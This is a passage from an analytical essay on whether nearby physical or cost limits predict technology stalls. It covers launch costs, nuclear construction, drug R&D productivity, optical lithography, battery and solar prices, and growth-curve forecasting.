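In Terzi and Nicoli's data, launch costs fell faster after 2010, the year of the first Falcon 9 flight. They credit the rocket's partial reusability, but SpaceX did not land a Falcon 9 booster until December 2015 or fly one again until March 2017. Jones wrote a year later that reuse had not yet cut costs.

The first big drop therefore came from building a throwaway rocket cheaply. SpaceX used nine identical engines on the first stage and made most parts itself, estimating that work it could do for a dollar would cost three to five dollars from a subcontractor. NASA used its cost model to estimate that developing the Falcon 9 under a traditional contract would cost $1,383 million, whereas SpaceX spent about $443 million.

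Reusing boosters kept the decline going. Saving propellant for landing reduces the payload, but SpaceX recovers nine of the rocket's ten engines. According to the company's president, refurbishing the first reused booster cost "substantially less than half" of building a new one. Reuse also let SpaceX fly far more often. It launched Falcon 9 over 165 times in 2025 and now carries about three-quarters of the world's payload. Terzi and Nicoli found that since 1995, such shifts to cheaper rockets have lowered the average more than improvements within each rocket family have. The average was $3,868 per kilogram in 2025.

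Launch prices are no longer falling along with costs. Nexithon Technologies' *The Launch-Price Paradox* (2026) gives a Falcon 9 list price of $69.85 million, or about $3,175 per kilogram for a full load, which is a little below the 2018 price after inflation. Launching a small satellite on a shared rocket costs $7,000 per kilogram, up from $5,000 in 2019, though general inflation accounts for much of that rise. In November 2026 Rocket Lab raised the price of its Neutron rocket, which has never flown, from $55 million to $70 million. Russell's *The Era of Cheap, Price-Per-Kilo Launch is Over, Launchers Say* (2026) reports that SpaceX is winding down the Falcon 9 and that its competitors think cheap pricing by the kilogram is over.

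The intended replacement is Starship, which SpaceX designed to be fully reusable. It has no published price, but Terzi and Nicoli cite an estimate of about $1,000 per kilogram for its first commercial flights. Their central forecast for the industry's average cost is $300 per kilogram by 2040, which would still be 27 times the cost of propellant. They also warn that a company with few rivals has little reason to pass on its savings, so the price could stall again with about eight halvings left.

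### Nuclear plants that cost more with practice

Physics is even less of an obstacle to cheap nuclear power. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) puts the cost of the two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia at $11,000 per kilowatt of capacity. If the owners must recover 8 percent of that cost each year and the reactors run 90 percent of the time, construction adds about $112 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. Staff and maintenance add perhaps $25 and fuel about $6. Fuel is then about 4 percent of the total, so free uranium would hardly change the price of the electricity.

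Raw materials account for little of the cost of building a nuclear plant. A plant of 1970s design contains roughly 40 tonnes of steel and 190 cubic metres of concrete per megawatt, which would cost less than $100 per kilowatt at ordinary prices. Construction costs would have to fall more than a hundredfold, or halve nearly seven times, to reach that level. This overstates the room for improvement, because a reactor needs special materials and precise machinery. But even if those made the true floor ten times as high, costs could still halve more than three times before reaching it.

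Costs nevertheless rose. Eash-Gates and colleagues examined 107 American nuclear plants and found that cost was multiplied by 2.15 each time cumulative capacity doubled. This is a *learning rate* of −115 percent, where the learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls per doubling. Costs also rose within each of the four standard designs that companies built most, so the average was not hiding improvement in those designs. In three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. Planners who followed industry guidelines would have expected costs to fall by about 6 percent per doubling.

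To find the causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues split the cost of one common type of plant into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect expenses such as engineering services, site supervision and temporary buildings made up 72 percent of the increase, although the reactor model had not changed. They then studied the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor, where they could work from design drawings. For each material,

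cost = volume × (material price + hourly wage / volume installed per hour)

Between 1976 and 1987, installation rates at nuclear plant construction sites fell by about 40 percent for steel and 50 percent for concrete. When a crew places concrete half as fast, the labor cost of each cubic metre doubles. After 1987, costs rose mainly because of a new Westinghouse reactor design that can cool itself in an emergency without pumps or operators, but needs a free-standing steel shell five times as thick as before. Productivity also failed to recover. At recent American sites, crews placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the guideline rate.

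Safety rules are the usual explanation for these cost increases. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute roughly 30 percent of the containment building's cost increase to safety inspections and checks that interfered with work on site. Lost working time was another cause. In a survey at six plants, craft workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, often because they lacked materials or tools, or because another crew was in the way. The 30 percent estimate is rough because the researchers had to judge what caused each change, and it covers only the containment building, which accounts for 3 to 4 percent of a plant's direct and indirect costs. It may also be too low, since some safety rules raised costs indirectly through redesign and low morale.

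Nuclear construction costs have varied abroad. Projects in France, Finland and Britain have run far over budget, while Japan's costs were stable between 1980 and 2011. China, Japan and South Korea have built quickly since 1990, although there are few independently checked figures for what they spent. Uranium and concrete have the same properties everywhere, so these differences between countries are evidence that physics did not cause the American increase. In the United States, Vogtle's two new reactors had cost about $35 billion by the time the second started up in 2024, compared with an original estimate of $14 billion.

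### Fewer drugs per research dollar

In 2012 the analyst Jack Scannell and colleagues counted the new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each billion dollars of industry research, adjusted for inflation. That number had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling roughly a hundredfold by 2010. They called the trend *Eroom's law* ("Moore" backwards) because many of the tools of drug research had improved as dramatically as computer chips over the same period. The number fell because companies were spending more on each drug, not because the FDA was approving fewer.

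The number of drugs approved per billion dollars of R&D spending has no physical ceiling, so nobody can calculate how much headroom remains. Chemistry doesn't supply a limit either. Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, notes that the number of compounds chemists could make is practically infinite. Approvals are also a poor guide to how close medicine is to any ceiling on health, such as the years of life it could still save, because a vaccine that protects billions of people and a cancer treatment that adds a few weeks of life each count as one drug. Current productivity can only be compared with the industry's own past, when it produced a hundred times as many drugs per dollar under conditions that no longer exist.

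Scannell and colleagues proposed four causes in 2012:

- New drugs must improve on an ever-growing stock of old ones, which they called the "better than the Beatles" problem. A drug's price often falls by about 90 percent when its patent expires, and such cheap generics now fill over 90 percent of American prescriptions.
- Regulators have demanded more evidence since the thalidomide disaster of the early 1960s, and have rarely relaxed a requirement.
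- Companies became used to solving problems by adding money and staff.
- They also put too much faith in molecular biology and in machines that test huge numbers of compounds.

Scannell's later work adds that the tests became less useful. Before trying a drug on patients, researchers try it on animals or cells, and these models differ in *predictive validity*, meaning how closely their ranking of drugs matches how well the drugs work in patients. Good models, such as those for bacterial infections, led to good drugs, which became cheap generics and removed the incentive to look for more. Research moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which the models are poor. If this is right, past success helped to cause the decline. The effect could be large. According to Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, raising the correlation between a model's results and patients' results by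 0.1 can help as much as testing a hundred times as many compounds.

A popular alternative explanation for a slowdown is that researchers have already made the easy discoveries, the "low-hanging fruit". Scannell and Bosley (2016) object in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that people who say this usually judge how hard the remaining discoveries are by how much research now costs, which is what they are trying to explain. Explaining a slowdown by a ceiling that was itself estimated from the slowing trend is circular in the same way.

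The fall stopped around 2010. Annual approvals have roughly doubled since then, partly because genetics has produced better models of some rare diseases, though these drugs have fewer patients. Scannell told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars has since "bumped around flat". By another measure, productivity is still getting worse. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* estimates that the average cost of bringing a late-stage drug to market rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025, far more than inflation.

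### How common steady improvement is

Steadily falling costs are unusual, so these slowdowns may not be temporary interruptions of normal progress. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Only a few, including transistors, optical fibers, solar panels and batteries, have become exponentially cheaper. Coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, because better extraction methods have only made up for the loss of the easiest deposits.

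Oil companies have used carbon capture commercially for 50 years, injecting the carbon dioxide into wells to push out more oil, and Way and colleagues report that its cost has not declined at all. Under physical law, separating carbon dioxide from the exhaust of a coal plant takes at least 50 kilowatt-hours per tonne, or about $5 of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Capture at such plants generally costs more than $50 per tonne, at least ten times the cost of that energy.

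These examples are a reason not to presume that a stalled trend will restart. They don't give the probability that it will, since many technologies in the larger group never had a steady decline to resume. A remote ceiling rules out only one cause of a stall, so a forecaster who predicts a recovery also needs a reason to think that somebody can remove the actual cause and will want to.

### Evidence that could have separated the cases

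The reason for the slowdown in launch was in print by 1996. Jones cites Wertz and Larson's *Reducing Space Mission Cost*, published that year, which recommended simpler rockets with fewer parts, higher production rates and designs that put cost before performance. It also said that large savings would need completely new rockets and that institutions were standing in the way. These changes required no scientific discovery, and one determined company could make most of them alone. A reactor builder has less freedom, because utilities, contractors, suppliers and regulators all affect what happens on site. In drug research, a major cause of the decline is the existing stock of cheap and effective medicines, which nobody would want to remove.

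Rockets and nuclear plants also differed in how long another attempt took. SpaceX's first rocket, the small Falcon 1, failed three times between 2006 and 2008 before it reached orbit, and the company survived. American utilities started only two nuclear projects between the 1990s and 2020, and abandoned one, in South Carolina, after spending $9 billion.

Other evidence would have helped a forecaster less. The Saturn V had already reached orbit at under a third of the later average cost, which proved that cheaper launches were possible. But early American reactors were also far cheaper than later ones, and reactor costs did not come back down. Cost trends within each design would have misled the forecaster. Terzi and Nicoli found that before 1995 costs rose within rocket families, just as they did within reactor designs, so a forecaster using those trends would have expected launch costs to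 follow the same path as reactor costs.

The right evidence is easy to pick out once the outcomes are known, and three cases can't show how reliable it is. Even the correct diagnosis of 1996 included no date, and the Falcon 9 didn't fly until fourteen years later. A better clue to the timing came in 2008, when NASA signed a $1.6 billion contract with SpaceX for 12 cargo flights to the space station. SpaceX then had a new design and a customer willing to pay for it, two years before the price fell.

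## Limits that were predicted and then exceeded

Technologies have sometimes passed limits that experts had calculated were near. Chip makers now print lines about a hundred times finer than the limit experts predicted for their machines in the late 1970s, and the cost of solar power has repeatedly fallen below assumed minimums. The physics in these predictions was mostly sound. The mistakes were in the other numbers used, which described the machines, materials and customers of the day.

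### The 1.44-micrometre limit on optical lithography

The limit on optical aligners, the earlier example of a design-bound limit, came from the Rayleigh formula:

resolution = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

Resolution is the width of the finest line, so smaller is better. The process constant, k₁, depends mainly on the light-sensitive coating (the *resist*) and on how well the factory controls the process. The experts whose calculation Henderson reconstructed used a k₁ of 1, an aperture of 0.167 and a wavelength of 0.24 micrometres. Aligners in the late 1970s used light of 0.436 micrometres and could print lines of about 2.6. (Henderson calls the shorter wavelength the "i-line", a name that normally refers to light of 0.365 micrometres. With that wavelength the limit would have been 2.2.)

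Besides the limits of the mirrors in their aligners, experts had a second reason for holding the aperture at 0.167. A larger aperture reduces the *depth of focus*, the distance above and below the silicon surface within which the image stays sharp:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / (numerical aperture)²

Because the aperture is squared here, enlarging the lens shrinks the depth of focus faster than it shrinks the line width. With k₁ at 1, dividing this formula by the first gives a depth of focus of 0.5/aperture times the line width. Chip makers wanted it to be at least three times the line width, so the aperture could not exceed 0.5/3, or 0.167. That left only the wavelength to improve. Experts concluded that X-rays or electron beams, which have much shorter wavelengths than light, would replace optical aligners before the end of the 1980s.

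### How the limit moved

Both reasons for the small aperture disappeared within about ten years. Aligners with glass lenses replaced those with mirrors. The Japanese firms Nikon and Canon, which had long experience in optics, entered the industry and made a series of breakthroughs in lens design. Chip makers also got better at keeping the silicon in focus. By 1994 the leading chip makers needed a depth of focus only about equal to the line width, which allows an aperture of 0.5. Meanwhile, better resists and process control brought k₁ down to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories.

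Putting these changes into the formula one at a time, followed by two later technologies, gives:

| Stage | k₁ | Wavelength (µm) | Aperture | Finest line (µm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-1970s prediction | 1 | 0.24 | 0.167 | 1.44 |
| Larger lenses | 1 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Less depth of focus | 1 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Better resists and control | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Immersion, from about 2007 | 0.27 | 0.193 | 1.35 | 0.039 |
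| Extreme ultraviolet, from 2019 | 0.32 | 0.0135 | 0.33 | 0.013 |

The wavelength is the same in the first four rows. Experts had expected progress to come only from shorter wavelengths, but the calculated limit fell sixfold because the two terms they had treated as constants changed.

In 1994 the industry put the limit of optical lithography at about 0.2 micrometres and, at the rate chips were shrinking, expected to need a replacement within three or four years. That forecast was also wrong. Manufacturers moved to lasers with a wavelength of 0.193 micrometres, then filled the gap between the lens and the silicon with water. A lens working through air cannot have a numerical aperture above 1, but immersion in water raised the aperture to 1.35.

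Manufacturers next turned to *multiple patterning*. In one version, the manufacturer prints half of the lines in one exposure and fits the other half between them in a second. In another, the manufacturer coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removes the line, which leaves two narrow walls in its place. The Rayleigh formula limits only how closely a single exposure can pack lines together, so a factory can pack them more closely with extra steps, although each one adds to the cost. In *Forecasting Optical Lithography*, Flagello, who worked for Nikon, reported that by 2016 factories were printing features at a twentieth of the wavelength of their light, or about 0.01 micrometres, and wrote, "Nobody predicted this."

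The replacement for these methods was late. Flagello notes that forecasters had expected mass production of the "45-nanometre" generation of chips, which arrived in about 2007, to use extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 0.0135 micrometres. The technique was still not ready in 2016, and the first chips made with it went on sale in 2019. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum and focus it with mirrors. Its wavelength is so short that researchers at first called the technique soft X-ray lithography. The 1970s experts were therefore arguably right that something like X-rays would replace ordinary light, but this happened about thirty years after the date they gave.

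### What physics fixed in the Rayleigh formula

Physics allows more extreme values for two of the terms than the experts used. When a single exposure prints evenly spaced lines, k₁ can't fall below 0.25, because the lens has to capture at least two of the beams that the pattern splits the light into. The aperture can't exceed the refractive index of whatever lies between the lens and the silicon, which is 1 for air and 1.44 for water. With both terms at these limits, light with a wavelength of 0.24 micrometres could print lines of 0.06 micrometres through air, 24 times finer than the experts' limit. The wavelength has no minimum that matters here, though shortening it creates practical difficulties with light sources, lenses and resists.

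Henderson argues that the experts' mistake lay in their assumptions rather than their physics. After years of refining one design, they no longer noticed what surrounded it, and they mistook "levels of current performance" for absolute limits. Everyone in the industry took the assumed aperture and depth of focus for granted, so nobody had to defend them. The formula then made the result look more precise than its inputs were.

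Henderson spent eighteen months in the industry and interviewed more than a hundred people, so the account of what people in the industry believed is well supported. It is harder to draw the broader conclusion from lithography alone that predictions based on a technology's internal logic are likely to mislead. Henderson chose lithography because it had lasted unexpectedly long, and a study of airliner speeds would have suggested the opposite.

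### Self-fulfilling limits

If enough firms believe a technology is nearly exhausted and move their engineers to the expected successor, the old technology stops improving and the forecast looks correct, even if the predicted limit was false. Henderson points out that if X-ray aligners had taken over on schedule, historians could have used the Rayleigh formula to explain the end of optical lithography, and the explanation would have seemed obvious.

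X-ray lithography was a candidate to replace optical lithography, and IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on it. But other firms kept improving optical lenses and resists, which raised the standard X-ray lithography had to meet. The designers of the first X-ray aligners aimed at lines of 1 to 1.5 micrometres. By 1994 an X-ray aligner had to print lines of about 0.1 micrometres to be worth buying. The *masks*, the templates that carry the pattern, were a particular problem because an X-ray mask had to be the same size as the printed pattern. An optical mask was typically five times that size, so a flaw in it mattered less.

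Disk drives provide better evidence for self-fulfilling limits. Christensen (1992), in *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part I*, found that some manufacturers got much more performance out of the same components than others did. A physical limit should have stopped all of them at about the same level, so the firms that gave up early had not reached a limit of the component. Christensen concluded that a lack of progress may be the result of a forecast that a technology is maturing, rather than the reason for it. The comparison doesn't prove that the forecast caused the stall, because differences in skill could also explain why some firms went further.

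Firms that switched early to new component technologies gained no strategic advantage over those that kept improving the old ones. This finding counts against Foster's advice on when to abandon a mature technology. According to Henderson, Christensen thought disk drives were too complex for anyone to forecast their limits accurately.

The threat of replacement can also push an old technology to improve. Henderson cites work by Utterback and Kim on gas lighting, which improved so much when electric light arrived that it nearly bankrupted Edison's company. A forecaster who measured the progress of gas lamps before then would have learned little about how good they could become. Cuts in research spending can cause a slowdown that looks like a physical limit, so comparing firms that still invest with firms that don't is a better test of a limit than the slowdown alone.

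### Materials costs and battery prices

The price of lithium-ion batteries fell so quickly in the 2010s that simple projections led to absurd results. Forecasters mostly used *learning curves*, which assume that the learning rate per doubling of production stays constant. A curve like this eventually predicts a battery that costs less than the metal inside it. Hsieh, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning only buys you so much*, corrected the problem by applying the learning curve only to the part of the price above the cost of materials:

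pack price = materials cost + manufacturing part × (production / starting production)^(−b)

Here b sets the speed of learning. From prices between 2010 and 2016, Hsieh and colleagues estimated that each doubling of production cut the manufacturing part of the price by 16.5 percent. Suppose a pack costs $200 per kilowatt-hour, of which $60 is materials and $140 is manufacturing. The first doubling takes $23 off the manufacturing part, so the price falls by almost 12 percent. After five doublings the pack costs $117, and the sixth takes off only $9, or 8 percent. The price falls more slowly even though manufacturers are learning as quickly as before.

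The materials cost also has a floor, which is the price of the minerals. Battery makers buy processed chemicals, and Hsieh and colleagues applied a second learning curve to the processing. This curve was much flatter, at 3.5 percent per doubling, because chemical companies already knew the processes well.

Hsieh and colleagues forecast that a pack of *NMC* batteries, whose positive electrode contains nickel, manganese and cobalt, would cost about $124 per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with a range of $93 to $140. They thought the price was unlikely to fall to $100, the level at which electric cars were expected to compete with petrol cars. They expected materials to make up about half of the price, up from 12 percent in 2015. An ordinary learning curve gave $77 for 2030. When they ran two more elaborate published models with their own production figures, they got $33 and $46, both below the projected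 cost of the materials.

By 2025, the average NMC pack was already cheaper than Hsieh and colleagues had forecast for 2030. *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025), the research company BloombergNEF's summary of its annual survey, put the average NMC pack at $128 per kilowatt-hour. That figure appears to support the forecast, but Hsieh and colleagues worked in 2017 dollars, and American consumer prices rose by about 31 percent between 2017 and 2025. In 2017 dollars, the pack cost about $98 per kilowatt-hour, which was also below the $100 mark and close to the bottom of the range.

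The bottom of the range assumed that minerals would stay at their 2016 prices, which Hsieh and colleagues called quite unlikely because the price of cobalt had already more than tripled. Their central forecast had cobalt rising by $13.30 per kilogram every year, which would take it from about $25 in early 2016 to more than $200 by 2030. In 2025 cobalt cost less than $60, even after the Democratic Republic of Congo, the largest producer, had restricted exports. The assumptions about mineral prices accounted for $31 of the $124, so most of the forecast's error could have come from them. Faster growth in production than the model assumed may explain some of the rest.

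*LFP* batteries, whose positive electrode is lithium iron phosphate and contains no nickel or cobalt, became cheaper still. BloombergNEF put the average LFP pack at $81 in 2025, or about $62 in 2017 dollars. That is slightly less than Hsieh and colleagues expected the active materials alone to cost in an NMC pack in 2030. They had named new chemistries as the way to get below the floor, but they assumed that Chinese car makers would continue to move from LFP to NMC because NMC stores more energy per kilogram. The market later moved toward LFP instead. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), LFP batteries and NMC batteries with little cobalt now make up the vast majority of the electric-car market, so the price of cobalt affects battery costs much less than before. The IEA adds that LFP is cheaper partly because many LFP packs go into stationary storage, where weight hardly matters.

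Cheap materials don't guarantee a low price, however. Sodium-ion batteries contain no lithium, but their cells cost $80 per kilowatt-hour in China in 2026, compared with $58 for LFP cells, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). Hsieh and colleagues calculated that the chemicals in a lithium-sulphur battery would cost $14, about a quarter of the figure for NMC, but those batteries lose capacity too quickly to be useful in cars.

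### The price rise of 2026

BloombergNEF's latest survey, published on 1 December 2026, found that the average price across all battery chemistries rose by 5 percent after inflation, to $117 per kilowatt-hour. This might look like the materials floor taking effect. It was only the second annual rise since the survey began in 2010, and the first, in 2022, followed a jump in the cost of raw materials.

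Materials are only part of the explanation this time. Kothari reports in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that prices rose 16 percent in North America, where tariffs and local production added to costs, but fell 4 percent in Europe. Lithium trades on a world market, so a materials floor should have raised prices in most places at once. Packs for electric cars rose 2 percent, to $104, while packs for stationary storage rose 23 percent, to $89. Joule Post attributes the jump in storage prices to unexpectedly strong demand in China, which tightened the supply of LFP cells while materials also became more expensive. BloombergNEF expects the average price to fall again in 2027.

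A cost floor based on material prices can change within months. An executive at the energy company Envision estimated that the price of lithium carbonate, the form in which battery makers often buy lithium, had dropped from a high of about 210,000 yuan per tonne to around 80,000. That drop alone could cut the cost of a storage system by more than 15 percent, according to 陆 (2026), in *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

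Physics fixes the minimum quantity of lithium. Each lithium ion carries one unit of charge, so a battery running at 3.7 volts needs at least 70 grams of lithium per kilowatt-hour, however well the factory is run. About 370 grams of lithium carbonate contain that much lithium and would cost roughly $11 at the higher of the two prices and $4 at the lower. Hsieh and colleagues were right that materials set a minimum cost for a given chemistry. But the level of that minimum depended on commodity prices, which nobody could forecast for 2030, and on buyers continuing to want the same chemistry.

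### Cost floors in models of solar power

The cost floors for solar power had even less basis in physics. Climate policy relies on *integrated assessment models*, which simulate how the world's economy and energy system might develop and usually calculate the cheapest way to meet a climate target. Many of them include a learning curve for solar power, so panels get cheaper as more are built. A model that accounts for these future savings may produce a plan in which an implausible number of panels are built almost at once. Way and colleagues explain that modellers prevent this by limiting how fast solar power can grow and by setting cost floors.

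Modellers therefore used the floor to keep the model's behavior reasonable, with little evidence for where to put it. Way and colleagues collected cost floors published between 1997 and 2020 and found that actual costs had repeatedly fallen below them. They know of no empirical evidence for such floors and don't use floors in their own forecasts.

They also examined 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The results, compounded over the ten years, were far from what happened:

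| | Fall per year | Cost in 2020 if 2010 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 77 |
| Faster than every projection | 6% | 54 |
| Actual | 15% | 20 |

At the end of the decade, solar systems cost about a quarter of the average projection. The cost floors in the models were not the only cause of the error, because the models' limits on growth also slowed learning. The teams could fairly say they offered scenarios rather than forecasts, but governments used the results to plan, and the projections were all too high. A 2010 forecast for 2020 that used a plain learning curve with no floor was far more accurate.

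Solar power does have a physical ceiling, but it applies to efficiency. The cost of a watt depends on two things:

cost per watt = cost per square metre / watts per square metre

A silicon cell can convert at most about 29 percent of sunlight into electricity, unless the manufacturer adds a layer of a second material. Typical panels went from roughly 15 percent in 2010 to 20 percent in 2020, which by itself would have cut the cost per watt by a quarter. The actual fall was 80 percent, so most of it came from making and installing each square metre more cheaply, which the efficiency ceiling does not limit. Manufacturers reduced their silicon use from about 16 grams per watt in 2004 to about 2 today by cutting thinner slices and wasting less. At $20 per kilogram, that lowers the silicon cost from 32 cents per watt to 4 cents.

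Hsieh and colleagues argue that no learning curve can continue to zero, and they may still be right even though forecasts without floors have succeeded. A floor makes little difference while materials are a small share of the cost, but it matters more as that share grows. Way and colleagues tested their method on forecasts of up to 20 years for about 50 technologies. The method could work well over that period and still fail later, once materials make up most of the cost.

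### In defence of calculated limits

No technology in these cases broke a law of nature. The Rayleigh formula still describes every aligner, no battery stores a kilowatt-hour with less lithium than its chemistry requires, and no silicon cell has exceeded its theoretical maximum efficiency. A defender of physical limits can argue that the predictions failed because people put the wrong numbers into the laws.

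This is correct, but it helps a forecaster less than it seems to. A physical law gives a limit only after someone supplies the inputs, and in 1978 nobody could have known what lenses would be like in 1990. One solution is to do the calculation twice, first with today's values and then with the most extreme values that physics allows. Henderson reports that aligners printed lines 10 to 15 micrometres wide in the late 1960s. By 1978 the width was 2.6 micrometres, so it had been halving about every four and a half years. At that pace, lines would have reached the experts' limit of 1.44 micrometres in about 1982, but would not have reached 0.06 micrometres, the finest that the same light could ever print through air in one exposure, until about 2002. A forecaster who had seen both dates would have had much less confidence in the first.

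The second date was a safer guide, but the industry eventually got past 0.06 micrometres too, by using light of a shorter wavelength and putting water between the lens and the wafer. A limit that can't be exceeded in such ways is usually too distant to help forecast the next ten years. For example, a battery's price can't fall below the cost of its lithium, but that cost is only a few dollars, which is too low to help forecast prices for 2030.

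The gap between the two calculations is small for heat engines. Going from the 565 °C that steam plants can withstand to the 1,600 °C of the best gas turbines raises the Carnot bound only from 64 to 84 percent, a factor of 1.3. The gap is much larger for lithography, where changing just the aperture and k₁ moved the limit by a factor of 24. A forecaster in 1978 could have done that calculation without predicting any inventions, and would have seen that the 1.44-micrometre limit depended mostly on the lens making and chip manufacturing of the time.

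## Does distance to a ceiling improve a stall forecast?

In 1978, lithography experts had a physical formula and a limit less than one halving away, and their forecast was wrong. The same method, applied to airliners in 1936, would have dated the end of their growth in speed almost correctly. The argument that leads from a nearby ceiling to a stall has four premises:

1. The measure that the forecaster cares about has a ceiling.
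2. The forecaster knows the value of the ceiling independently of the trend.
3. Progress gets harder as headroom shrinks.
4. No change of design will move the ceiling or get round it.

If all four premises hold, a technology close to its ceiling is more likely to stall. A real, known and inescapable ceiling alone shows that growth at the old rate must end by a certain date. If progress also gets harder, growth will probably slow before then, so a slowdown can be a sign of a ceiling.

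### Where each premise can fail

Solar power's physical ceiling limits panel efficiency, which is only one factor in the cost per watt. In 2010 the efficiency of typical panels had slightly less than one doubling left, yet the cost per watt fell by 80 percent in the next ten years. The ceiling could still rule out some forecasts. From 2010 onwards, better efficiency could at most halve the cost per watt, so a forecast that needed more than that from efficiency was bound to fail. Working out such a bound requires a formula that connects the limited quantity to the one in the forecast, which exists for solar cost but not for drug approvals per research dollar.

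Forecasters have to get the ceiling from outside the trend because early data contain little information about it. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* explains that the data may contain none at all if one factor slows growth at the start and a different one slows it at the end. The first people to buy a product, for example, may behave quite differently from the last. The lithography experts calculated their ceiling from optics, but with inputs taken from the machines of the day. Because factories replace their lenses slowly, a limit on present equipment is a fair guide to the next few years, which would have justified a forecast for 1980 better than one for the end of the decade.

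Airliners are a counterexample to the idea that progress gets steadily harder. By 1952 their cruising speed was already more than nine-tenths of the speed at which drag rises sharply. They took 16 years to get that far, while a logistic curve with the same ceiling and the same speed and growth rate in 1936 would have taken about 30. Anyone waiting for a slowdown would have had almost no warning. The headroom calculation still applies to a sudden stop, and it works best when growth continues at full speed until the end. But the case weakens the use of a slowdown as a sign of a nearby ceiling. Drug research weakens it further, because finding new drugs became much harder with no apparent ceiling.

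The most serious objection is that engineers may adopt a new design with a higher ceiling. A 1960 forecast that American steam plants would stay at 40 percent efficiency would have been right for decades, but the same forecast about all American power stations would have been badly wrong because of gas turbines. A nearby ceiling therefore supports a forecast about a particular design, over a period too short for engineers to replace it. That period is hard to estimate, since the limit on optical aligners moved within about ten years even though chip makers kept using light.

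### Ten cases compared

| Trend | Kind of ceiling | Headroom when growth slowed | Limit named beforehand? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of US steam plants, 1960 | Regime barrier (steel), below a law-based limit | 1.2 to the steam-plant limit, 1.6 to the Carnot bound | Carnot bound yes, trouble with steel no | Stalled; gas plants later passed 60% |
| Airliner speed, 1958 | Regime barrier | About 1 | Yes | Stalled; Concorde failed commercially |
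| Processor clock speed, 2004 | Regime barrier (heat), from a law-based limit on voltage | About 1, for voltage | Yes, though the industry still projected faster clocks | Stalled; transistor density kept rising |
| German wheat yields, 1999 | Design-bound (photosynthesis) | About 2.5 overall, 1.2 for the harvest index | Unclear | Possible plateau, but the data are noisy |
| Launch cost, early 1970s | Cost floor (propellant) | About 1,700 | No nearby limit | Little progress for decades, then large falls |
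| US nuclear construction cost | Cost floor (materials) | More than 100 for recent plants | No nearby limit | Kept rising |
| Drugs per research dollar, from 1950 | None known | Unknown | No | Fell a hundredfold by 2010, then roughly flat |
| Computer chess, 1987 | None known | Unknown | No | Beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Optical lithography, late 1970s | Design-bound | 1.8, but growth had not slowed | Yes | Lines are now about 100 times finer |
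| Solar power cost, 1997–2020 | Assumed cost floors | Varied, but growth had not slowed | Yes | Fell below the floors repeatedly |

Progress in steam plants, airliners and processor clock speeds slowed when each was within a factor of two of a limit that physicists could calculate, and none returned to its earlier rate of growth. Lithography and solar power, the two trends that passed a named limit, had not slowed when experts named it. A slowdown together with an independently known ceiling may therefore be a more reliable sign of a stall than either alone. Among the trends that slowed with no limit nearby or known, space launch and computer chess recovered, but nuclear construction and drug research did not.

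Ten cases can suggest this pattern but are too few to establish it, and the threshold of "within a factor of two" was chosen after the outcomes were known. Steam plants also fit the pattern less well than they appear to from the numbers, because the immediate cause of their stall was the steel rather than the physical ceiling.

### Forecasts with a supplied ceiling

Textbooks such as Joseph Martino's *Technological Forecasting for Decision Making* (1993) have long advised forecasters to set a growth curve's ceiling from what they know about the technology, instead of estimating it by fitting the curve to the data. Researchers have mostly tested growth curves on adoption, such as the number of households with a telephone, where the ceiling is the size of the market.

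Two studies of product adoption give good reasons to expect the advice to work. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) examined the Bass model, the standard model of how a new product spreads, in which some people buy on their own initiative and others imitate them. Ceilings estimated from the adoption data were often close to the last observed value. Across twelve innovations, each 10 percent rise in observed adoption was associated with a rise of about 5 percent in the estimated ceiling. In simulations of typical marketing data, the estimated ceiling could be 20 percent too low. Estimates drifted more in models with extra free parameters, which suggests that fixing a parameter using outside information should help. *Problems in Predicting New Product Growth for Consumer Durables* (Heeler and Hustad, 1980)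 had earlier found that the Bass model was unstable with few data and predicted the peak in sales too early.

The review *Forecasting* (2020) recommends a cruder remedy, which is to choose the fit with the highest ceiling when several are plausible. It draws on a study of 35,000 S-curves fitted to simulated data. Fitted curves usually put the ceiling too low, and this rule corrects for that without any outside knowledge, but it would have been bad advice for airliners.

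Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam's comparisons of growth curves are less encouraging for supplied ceilings. In *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995), they fitted 17 models to 25 series of telephone ownership data from 15 countries, using 20 years of each series to forecast the next 10 or 11. The simple logistic, the Gompertz and a "local" version of the logistic did significantly better than more elaborate models. Meade and Islam estimated the ceilings as part of fitting the models and checked whether the estimates were plausible, so they did not test whether supplied ceilings work better than estimated ones. In a later review, *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations* (2001), they concluded that forecasts with a fixed ceiling estimated from the data are hard to beat.

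How can ceilings that come out too low produce forecasts that are hard to beat? Part of the answer is probably that the ceiling has little influence on the near future. Wagenvoort calculated when the world's solar capacity would reach two targets under three assumed ceilings, measured in terawatts (TW):

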